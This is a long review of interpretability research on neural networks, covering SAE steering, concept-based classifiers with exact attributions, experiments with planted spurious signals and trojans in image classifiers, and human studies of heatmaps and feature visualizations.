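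Steering means changing a feature to see how the model's text changes. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, reported that they could steer their Claude 3 Sonnet model with SAE features, and treated this partly as confirmation that they had interpreted the features correctly. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, reproduced the basic result on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. A feature labelled as coffee responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

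Other features worked less well. One labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket". When they strengthened a tennis feature and asked for a favourite sport, the answer changed from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1 and to tennis only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced mentions of coffee at a strength of 5, mentions of tea at 6, and faulty grammar at 8. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

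Ronge and colleagues selected these examples and do not estimate how often steering fails. Each printed result is also a single 70-token sample from a model whose output is partly random, so the mention of soccer may be due to chance. The coffin case is harder to dismiss because the feature's activations and the effect of suppressing it support the same conclusion. In that case the intervention worked as a test and exposed a wrong label. Ronge and colleagues conclude that, for safety-critical uses, researchers should study what a feature does to the output before asking what it represents. Żukowska and colleagues came closer to this with CLIP because they chose which edges to change based on the effect of patching them, not on a label.

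### A classifier that calculates with its concepts

The theorems on attribution suggest another approach, which is to restrict the kind of network so that a faithful explanation exists. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, do this for image classifiers. They start with B-cos networks, which replace the usual layer with one that has no constant terms. For a unit with a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1, the output is

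$$f(x) = (\hat w \cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat w, x)|^{B-1} = \tilde w(x) \cdot x$$

The layer's output is large only when the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. For a given input $x$, the layer computes a weighted sum of the input, with weights $\tilde w(x)$ that depend on $x$. A stack of such layers also computes a weighted sum, so the class score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the pixels.

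FaCT inserts an SAE into the middle of this network and passes only the SAE's reconstruction on to the later layers. The network therefore computes its answer from the SAE's features, with no error term left over. The score for a class is the sum of the features' contributions, and each feature's activation is the sum of contributions from the pixels. For one picture of a school bus, a feature for yellow supplied 4.3% of the class score.

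These sums describe the model's calculation exactly for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set, but each contribution only approximates how much the output would change if that feature were removed. For example, a single B-cos unit with $B = 2$, weights (0.8, 0.6) and input (3, 4) has an output of 4.61, and each input contributes 2.30. Setting the second input to 0 reduces the output to 1.92, a fall of 2.69 instead of 2.30, because the weights $\tilde w(x)$ change along with the input.

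Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also tested the contributions by experiment. When they removed features in order of contribution, the class score and accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the removals by older importance measures. In one of the earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after they removed only a few features, which turned out to contribute to every decision the network makes. The network depends heavily on such features, but they don't help a viewer understand why a particular image got its label. The contributions still ranked features better than the older measures did when the researchers left these features in place.

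The explanation can also help people understand errors. When the network labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", features for a ball, jerseys and limbs contributed to both scores. A heatmap for either class would not have made this clear. However, the researchers chose the names "ball" and "limbs" by interpreting the pictures, and the design does not guarantee that the names are right. An automatic method labelled the limbs feature "flexible".

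### A language model trained on labelled concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the names into the training as well. Their company, Guide Labs, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters called Steerling-8B. They define faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions, such as hiding a word or switching off a concept. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement. The change in output that the attribution predicts, $\hat\Delta\ell_y$, must be within a tolerance $\xi$ of the change that actually occurs:

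$$|\Delta\ell_y - \hat\Delta\ell_y| \le \xi$$

where $\ell_y$ is the model's score for the next piece of text $y$. The second is validity, which requires that the model met altered inputs of that kind during training. Black patches on MRI scans, for example, fail this condition unless the classifier saw such patches in training.

Steerling-8B meets the agreement condition for concepts through its last step, which adds up concept contributions $\phi_c(y)$ and a remainder $\rho(y)$:

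$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Steerling adds its concepts' contributions and a remainder directly to get the score. If two concepts contribute 3 and 1 and the remainder is 2, the score is 6, and switching off the first concept must leave exactly 3, with no margin for error. In FaCT, the effect of switching off a concept can't be predicted this exactly because the features pass through further layers whose weights depend on the input.

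For input words, the model meets the validity condition because it was trained to fill in masked words. A mask is therefore a familiar input that means "no information here". A word's importance is the change in the model's score when a mask replaces it. This measures only the effect of hiding one word at a time. If a passage names Paris twice and either mention is enough for the answer, hiding one may change nothing. Both mentions can then get an importance near zero, although hiding both would change the answer.

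The guarantee covers the final sum but not the transformer that computes how active each concept is. Madsen and colleagues call it "a targeted guarantee" and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The guarantee also does not cover the concepts' names, so a concept called "sports" might carry information about gender as well, which would make the label misleading even if the numbers were right. And if most of the score came from the remainder, the sum would be exact but nearly useless. Extra terms in the training objective discourage both problems, but whether they work has to be measured. Across models whose training computation differed by up to a factor of a thousand, the larger ones predicted concepts more accurately and passed more of their output through them.

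### The price of a guarantee

FaCT loses less than 3% accuracy on ImageNet compared with the B-cos network it starts from. That figure excludes any accuracy lost by choosing a B-cos network over an ordinary one. The researchers trained only the SAEs, so anyone who already has a B-cos network needs only modest extra training. A hospital with an ordinary classifier would first have to replace or convert it.

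Steerling-8B needed far more preparation, since no suitable set of concepts existed. Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label over a trillion tokens of training text. It then trained Steerling from scratch. Steerling scored within about 10% of the average of comparable open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of using less computation. Experiments with smaller models did separate them, and found that the concepts lowered performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. The concept module makes up 4% of the parameters at this size. Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1% in the largest models, but they have not trained one.

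Circuits and SAE features require no change to the network they explain, so a company can apply them to a model already in service. However, Żukowska and colleagues' method has to patch every edge at least once, and they have applied it only to medium-sized models. Each new model version would need a new search and new tests, and a good result would still apply only to the images and interventions tested.

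With FaCT and Steerling, the sums stay exact when users send unfamiliar data, which no test on a curated dataset can guarantee for an ordinary network. But the meanings assigned to the terms can be wrong on such data. People interpret FaCT's features by looking at ImageNet images, and Steerling learned its concepts from text that another model had labelled. A feature that looks like "jersey" in those images may respond to a hospital gown in a user's photograph, so the viewer would see the correct contribution with the wrong label.

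## Experiments with planted flaws and human viewers

Checking whether an explanation is right requires knowing what the network relies on, and nobody knows this for an ordinary trained network. Researchers therefore train a model to rely on a signal they chose, confirm that it does, and then see whether the explanation reveals that signal. They can also use the planted signal to test viewers, since a person may look at a faithful picture and still miss the flaw. In other experiments, which need no planted signal, researchers ask people to predict from pictures of a unit what will activate it, then check the predictions by running the network.

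### A classifier that relies on a hospital tag

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. They asked whether explanations would let her discover this before a hospital used the model.

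The experiments used flawed models for three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task, the training images of one class had one of three added signals: a small tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, that class was children before puberty, so a model can recognise the class by the signal and ignore the bones.

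A model trained on such images might still ignore the signal, so they measured its reliance. They took images without the signal $c$ that the model did not assign to the chosen class $j$, added the signal, and counted how often the answer changed to $j$. With $\hat y(x)$ for the model's answer and $x + c$ for the altered image, the spurious score is

$$\text{score}(c,j) = \Pr\big[\,\hat y(x + c) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\,\big]$$

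If pasting the tag onto 200 such X-rays moves 180 of them into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as flawed, and those that scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class counted as normal.

For a flawed model and a tagged X-ray, the right heatmap highlights the tag and nothing else. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are their results for the hand X-rays:

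| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on tagged images, against the right heatmap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against a heatmap of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed against normal model, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Flawed against normal model, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
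| Flawed model on blurred images, against the right heatmap | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The first row reports detection of a known signal. An engineer who already suspects the tag can collect tagged X-rays, compute the heatmap for the class that goes with the tag, and see that the heatmap highlights the tag.

The second row measures false alarms, which weaken the evidence in the first row. Normal models ignore the tag, but their heatmaps also highlighted it, only somewhat less than those of flawed models. For the dog photographs, the difference almost disappeared. The plain gradient scored 0.71 for flawed models and 0.76 for normal ones, so a highlighted tag was not evidence that the model relied on it.

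None of the methods produced an accurate heatmap for the blur, even on images that contained it. Similarity to the correct heatmap never exceeded 0.35 on any of the three tasks. Even a perfect heatmap might not have helped much, because it would have coloured the background, and a viewer would probably have concluded that the model was using the objects there rather than their sharpness.

### Confirming a suspected flaw and discovering an unsuspected one

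An engineer who doesn't suspect a flaw has no reason to pick out tagged X-rays. She may open only images without the tag, where the heatmap has no tag to highlight. The fourth row of the table is meant to capture this situation. A high value means that flawed and normal models produce similar heatmaps for ordinary images, so she would see nothing wrong.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from these values that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. The score of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports that conclusion. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the heatmaps from flawed and normal models did differ. But the engineer has only one model and nothing to compare it with. Two normal models from separate training runs might also differ just as much, and the measure does not include that comparison. The conclusion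 is probably right, but the fact that the tag is missing supports it better than these numbers do.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model trained on images in which researchers had planted a patch as a shortcut for sheep. The model learned to rely on the patch and often mistook sheep without it for cows. Grad-CAM, applied to one of these mistakes, could not point to the patch, whose absence had caused the mistake. The researchers identified the patch by tracing the prediction back to the training images that had influenced it and mapping which parts of those images mattered. This method requires the training images, which a hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot access.

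Selvaraju and colleagues repaired a classifier that relied on face and hairstyle to tell doctors from nurses. This was an easier case because nearly every photograph of a doctor or nurse shows those features, so the developers could have seen the problem in almost any image they opened.

Concept-based explanations have a similar limitation, because they test only the concepts an analyst chooses. When Adebayo and colleagues gave TCAV example images of the tag or the stripes, it detected that the flawed models depended on them. It largely failed to detect the blur, even when they tested for it. When they tested only the concepts a radiologist would normally choose, such as the wrist, the finger joints and the two forearm bones, they found no significant difference between flawed and normal models. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but the analyst still has to think of testing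 for something like a hospital tag, which is the hard part.

One way around this is to generate the concepts automatically. A method called ACE does this by cutting images into segments and testing groups of similar segments as concepts. In Adebayo and colleagues' trial, the cutting step isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Two hundred people decide whether to deploy

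Adebayo and colleagues also tested the explanations on 200 people. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and roughly a quarter had no familiarity with the subject. They looked at a dog breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

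| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues point out that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the flawed model, but some explanations did lower their ratings of it. People who saw only predictions gave both models a 4, while people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the flawed model a 3, the middle of the scale. An engineer who gave a 3 would hesitate to recommend the model, without necessarily being able to say what was wrong with it.

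The result for warned participants with SmoothGrad is more worrying. They knew there might be a visible signal, and heatmaps of this kind had highlighted such signals reasonably well, but they still gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, no lower than unwarned participants did. Only TCAV with a warning brought the median down to 2, and that group was also less enthusiastic about the normal model. The participants were rating a dog classifier and most were from outside medicine, so clinicians reading scans may behave differently.

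### Information that a classifier finds and a person may not

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown signal even if people overlook it. They replace the human viewer with a second network, which receives one explanation and must decide whether it came from a flawed or a normal model.

For each planted signal they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models. Explanations from 70 of each served to train the classifier, and explanations from the remaining 30 of each served to test it. The classifier therefore had to recognise flawed models it had never seen. If it were as good as possible, its average loss in bits would be

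$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}(P_{\text{flawed}}, P_{\text{normal}})$$

where $P_{\text{flawed}}$ and $P_{\text{normal}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers mostly fell too far short of the ideal for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, with 50% as chance.

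Cardozo and colleagues used two datasets of simple computer-drawn shapes and planted a signal, which was a small square, a stripe, or noise across the whole image. With heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on the first dataset and 99% to 100% on the second. On the second dataset, it was right at least 98% of the time even when the image lacked the signal and showed a shape that had never been paired with it. The researchers could see nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

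They also found that SSIM scores differed little between perfect heatmaps and pure noise. When they created examples of each and compared them with the right answer, the perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues report that two random images normally score well below 0.1, so the two teams probably calculated or scaled the index differently. Whatever the reason, a score such as 0.65 means little without knowing what a useless heatmap would score on the same images.

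There is strong evidence that heatmaps contain information about whether a model is flawed, at least for simple shapes, but it is much less clear that anyone could use it. The classifier learned from 140 models already labelled as flawed or normal, and all the flawed ones relied on the same signal. To build a similar training set, an engineer would have to produce 70 models with the same flaw as hers, which she could do only if she already knew what the flaw was. The scores do not show whether a classifier trained on models that relied on a stripe would detect one that relied on a square. A person could perhaps learn to see some of the difference with enough labelled examples and feedback, but the experiment included no human viewers.

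Newer work tries to bring unknown signals to a person's attention more directly. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a frozen model's activations into concepts without labels for the spurious signal. It then examines how each concept's activation would change if one training step corrected a mistake. Suppose a model relies on a tag to recognise arthritis. Correcting a missed case without the tag would strengthen the tag concept, and correcting a false alarm with the tag would weaken it. Concepts for real signs of arthritis should change much less lopsidedly. The method narrows a long list of concepts to a few suspicious ones, which a person still has to inspect and recognise. It also requires images with known diagnoses to identify the model's mistakes.

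*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups heatmaps from many images, each showing which regions contributed to a prediction, so that an auditor can look at recurring patterns instead of one image at a time. A tag that is always in the same corner should stand out, but a blurred background probably would not, for the same reason that it was hard to interpret in a single heatmap.

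### Triggers planted in an ImageNet classifier

A trojan is a planted association between a trigger in the input and a wrong output. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 of them in a classifier trained on ImageNet in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that caused the classifier to label a photograph "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin over the whole image. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that triggered the label "cicada". The patches worked at least 92% of the time, the styles at least 82%, and the objects only 31% to 43%.

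The first experiment tested 16 attribution methods on photographs that already contained a patch. This gave the methods a large advantage, because in practice the user would have to find such a photograph first. The experiment measured the correlation between each heatmap and the true position of the patch for 100 photographs. The baseline was an edge detector, which does not use the classifier.

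Most methods did little or no better than the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and three others did slightly better on average, but only occlusion beat it consistently on both networks tested. The measure may favour occlusion a little because it gives higher scores to heatmaps that cover the whole patch. If a network recognises the smiley by its mouth, a faithful heatmap would cover only the mouth and score lower. Still, if a method can't beat an edge detector on a trigger this strong, an engineer has little reason to trust it with a weaker one.

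Feature synthesis constructs images that push the classifier towards a chosen answer, without needing a photograph that contains the trigger. Feature visualization is one version of it. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own on 1,000 people. Each person saw pictures from one method, or from all nine together, and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

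No method helped people find the trigger more than half the time. Two standard feature visualizations, which used a common way of encoding the image, showed no convincing sign of working. Pictures of the "bullfrog" output were more useful than pictures of the hidden units that contributed most to it, perhaps because several units detect the trigger together and each also responds to other things. Nobody could reliably identify the visual styles with any method.

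The better methods came from research on fooling classifiers. One method designs patches that cause the wrong answer when pasted into other photographs, and uses an image generator to keep the patches recognisable. SNAFUE, one of Casper and colleagues' own methods, searches 265,457 natural images for ones that activate the network in a similar way to such patches, so the viewer sees a real object instead of a synthetic one. Showing all nine kinds of picture together gave the best average result, though not by a significant margin.

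This is a better result for discovery than any heatmap achieved, because the pictures showed people something that was not in their data. But the test was easier than real debugging, because participants chose from eight options that included the correct answer, and the researchers already knew which output to investigate. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so accidental flaws may be harder to find. They also say it is unclear how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a method.

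### Predicting what a unit responds to

The people in these studies were looking for a flaw in a whole model. A more basic question is whether viewers can learn how a single unit behaves from pictures of it. Geirhos and colleagues proved that the pictures don't guarantee this for networks in general, but viewers might still manage it for the networks that training actually produces.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such experiment on units inside a network, using GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little. These were either optimised images or top examples from ImageNet. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and had to pick the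 one that activated the unit strongly.

The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised images, 92% with top examples, and close to 50% with no reference pictures. With top examples, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, participants were also more confident and almost four seconds faster.

In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72% with optimised images and 91% with top examples. When they saw only one strongly activating picture, as in many publications, their scores fell to 64% and 73%. People with experience of neural networks did no better than others. Units that the method's inventors had picked as especially readable were not significantly easier than random ones, which counts against the common suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative.

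Top examples have an advantage here because both they and the test images are photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit responds to natural images. That seems right for a network in production. Supporters of optimised images, however, most often recommend them for separating the cause of an activation from things that merely occur alongside it, such as the dog from the grass, and whether they are better at this remains open.

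In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different place. The square reduced the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

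The experiment involved 323 crowd workers, with 50 people in each of five conditions after quality checks. Those who saw optimised images were right 67% of the time, and those who saw top examples, a mixture of both, or top examples with everything but the most important patch blurred were right 66% to 67%. People with no reference pictures were right 60% of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers.

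Choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer part of the photograph. Neither rule requires any knowledge of the unit, so the 67% accuracy with the visualizations was about four points higher than someone could achieve by ignoring them.

The blurred examples marked the important patch but still didn't help more than ordinary photographs, which suggests that telling the dog from the grass wasn't the only difficulty. Part of the difficulty may lie in the task, since a square of fixed size often can't cover exactly what the unit responds to, and people did better when the two squares differed more in their effect. But the results don't support the idea that optimised images are better at revealing causes.

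### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and networks in use today are much larger. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The largest had 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. In total, more than 1,900 people judged 767 units.

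People shown top examples answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better with larger networks or networks trained on larger datasets, and they did slightly worse with the two most modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than with GoogLeNet. Optimised images helped less than top examples for every network the researchers tested them on.

One of the nine networks was trained to resist small changes to its input, a method Gathers and colleagues recommend to get readable images. People interpreted its optimised images significantly better than those of the same network with ordinary training, which supports the recommendation. Top examples were far more helpful even for this network.

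In all these tests, the two photographs came from the extreme ends of a unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tested two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs. They took the strongly activating one from the 99th percentile, so about one photograph in 100 would have activated the unit more. Accuracy dropped sharply with top examples and almost to chance with optimised images. With top examples, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that were easiest at the extremes were not reliably the easiest on the harder versions.

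The activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. This weakens the objection that the harder test was unfair because a unit might respond to different things at different strengths. For a company with a network in service, the drop matters more than the 80%, because nearly all of its users' photographs will activate any given unit below its 99th percentile.

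Checking all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would also be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. None of these three experiments included the newer visualizations from Görgün and colleagues or from Zhou and colleagues, which people find clearer.

### When people and metrics rank the same heatmaps

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers would like to replace them with computed scores such as deletion and insertion. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared the two approaches on the same heatmaps. They recruited graduates in information and communication technology through an online platform and analysed the results of 166. Each person saw heatmaps from only one of three methods, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME.

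In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs from one ImageNet class with their heatmaps. They estimated how accurate a ResNet50 classifier was on that class, and then predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly. Afterwards they rated their trust and satisfaction. Some of the results were:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
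| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Share of the heatmap inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

People did best with Grad-CAM, though by small margins, and its lead over guided backpropagation on single photographs was not statistically significant. Guided backpropagation came first on four of the seven computed metrics, including deletion. Its heatmaps hardly changed when Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues scrambled a network's upper layers. The three groups reported about the same trust and satisfaction, so asking people which heatmaps they liked would not have identified the more useful ones.

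Kares and colleagues also checked whether viewers' estimates were more accurate for classes with better metric scores. Better deletion scores went with more accurate estimates only in the guided backpropagation and LIME groups. In the LIME group, better insertion scores went with larger errors. With only 12 classes, a few unusual ones could produce such patterns, so these results are weak evidence that any particular metric helps or misleads. They are stronger evidence that such metrics should not yet replace human viewers.

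The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them helped. A participant who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only as often as the classifier. ResNet50 misclassifies about a quarter of typical ImageNet photographs, well below the best group's 37% error rate, although the photographs in the study may have been harder than average. Kares and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Colin and colleagues in which Grad-CAM improved people's predictions for one classifier but not for two others.

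## Experiments that change the dataset behind an explanation

Top examples, concept scores and written labels all come from running a network on a reference dataset, so they reflect both the network and the dataset. When people used top examples to predict which photographs would activate a unit, the examples and the test photographs both came from ImageNet, but a company's users send photographs from outside that dataset.

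For example, a unit in a photograph classifier might have an activation of about 10 when the picture contains a horse, about 8 when it contains a pool table, and 0 otherwise. If the unit's gallery of top examples is drawn from photographs of house interiors, which include pool tables but no horses, every example will show a pool table. The label "pool table" will also predict the unit's activations on other interiors perfectly. If the classifier is then used on holiday photographs, where 3 in 100 show a horse and 1 in 100 shows a pool table, the unit will be active on 4 photographs in every 100, and the label will be right for only one of them.

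Adding horses to the reference dataset would not necessarily fix this, because ten photographs of horses would replace every pool table in the gallery. Network Dissection can also miss the pool tables. Only 0.5% of positions exceed its threshold, so if horses fill 1% of all positions, the threshold falls among the activations for horses and excludes every pool table.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates and report their uncertainty. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper also points out that uncertainty from sample size is only part of the problem. A million more photographs of interiors would make the label "pool table" look more certain, but it would still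 be wrong for most of the holiday photographs that activate the unit.

### One scene classifier and two sets of photographs

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the reference dataset affects explanations of a real network. They took a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, once with 19,733 photographs from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both datasets belong to Broden, the collection that Bau and colleagues assembled for Network Dissection.

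Their simplest method looks for the labelled concepts that best predict the classifier's answer, with a penalty that keeps the list short. For "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, but tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

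For Network Dissection, they labelled 123 units with each dataset, and 60 of the units got very different labels. These are some of the labels, with their overlap scores:

| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 185 | chair (0.077) | horse (0.153) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | tv (0.086) |
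| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |

Units like 239 might respond to both things. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that a unit's score for the label it got from the other dataset was usually below 0.04, the level at which Network Dissection counts a unit as a detector. But a low score can also mean that the concept is rare in the dataset. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. If a dog fills a tenth of the picture, dogs cover 1.2% of all positions in Pascal and 0.05% in ADE20k, while the unit's mask covers 0.5% in both. Even a perfect dog detector could then score at most 0.42 in Pascal (0.5 divided by 1.2) and 0.10 in ADE20k (0.05 divided by 0.5). A unit that responds to both dogs and chairs could therefore easily be labelled "dog" using one dataset and "chair" using the other.

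For TCAV, the researchers compared two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each dataset. Both vectors usually separated images with the concept from images without it in their own dataset, but their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged less than 0.1. It was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock". Two random vectors in 512 dimensions, the width of this network's last layer, typically have a similarity of about ±0.04, so many of these pairs were hardly more alike than random ones.

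Some of that difference may not come from the datasets. With hundreds of dimensions, many directions can separate the same two groups of images, and the main results do not compare vectors from two halves of one dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concept-based explanations are usable only for images from the same distribution as the reference dataset. That seems a little too strong, since they tested only one scene classifier and about half of the Network Dissection labels stayed the same or similar. The result is still serious for anyone who wants to rely on a particular label, because the ADE20k results alone could not have shown which labels would change.

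### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

If a list explains "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower", the reader will assume that the network first recognises the toilet and the shower, then uses them to identify the bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that that order would be odd if toilets were harder for the network to recognise than bathrooms.

To check, they trained a linear classifier for each concept on the features of an ordinary image network. They measured its average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks images containing the concept above the others, and adjusted it for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes those concepts are supposed to explain. For a dataset of 200 bird species with labelled markings and body parts, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. The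 scene class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five most important concepts in its explanation scored between 9.6% (screen door) and 39.9% (toilet).

The comparison favours the classes, because training adjusted all the scene network's weights to recognise them, whereas each concept got only a linear classifier on top of a finished network. The network might also combine a poor toilet detector with several other poor detectors and still recognise bathrooms well. But the gap is so large that it is also plausible that the network recognises bathrooms in some other way, and that toilets appear in the explanation because bathrooms contain them.

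The same paper tested how many concepts people can handle by dividing 125 online workers into four groups and showing each person ten photographs. Three groups had to mark which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present and then say which of four classes the model had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example photographs for each class instead of concepts.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
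|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts in the image that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per image (seconds) | 17.4 | 27.5 | 46.2 | 11.6 |
| Correct predictions of the model's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

All groups did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The differences between them in the last row are small compared with the spread between individuals, so the study gives no good reason to prefer concepts to plain examples, which took less time.

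Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts per explanation, based mainly on people's preferences. When asked to trade simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8. The participants had little experience of machine learning, and developers might tolerate longer lists. Network Dissection draws on more than 1,000 concepts, and in production, an explanation that keeps fewer of them is more likely to omit the one that matters for an unusual input.

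### A BERT unit with three meanings

The same problem occurs with text, where the change of meaning can be more complete. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model that turns a sentence into vectors of 768 numbers. They took one vector from the last layer for each of 624,712 sentences, treated each of the 768 numbers as the activation of a unit, and looked at the ten sentences that activated a unit most. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

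On Quora, the top examples for unit 221 were questions about the meaning of song titles. In the Wikipedia passages, they were sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they were descriptions of people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have found a clear and convincing pattern.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from units and in 14% of the randomly selected sets. Across the four collections, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers. A clear pattern in a gallery is therefore no evidence that the unit is a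 meaningful part of the network.

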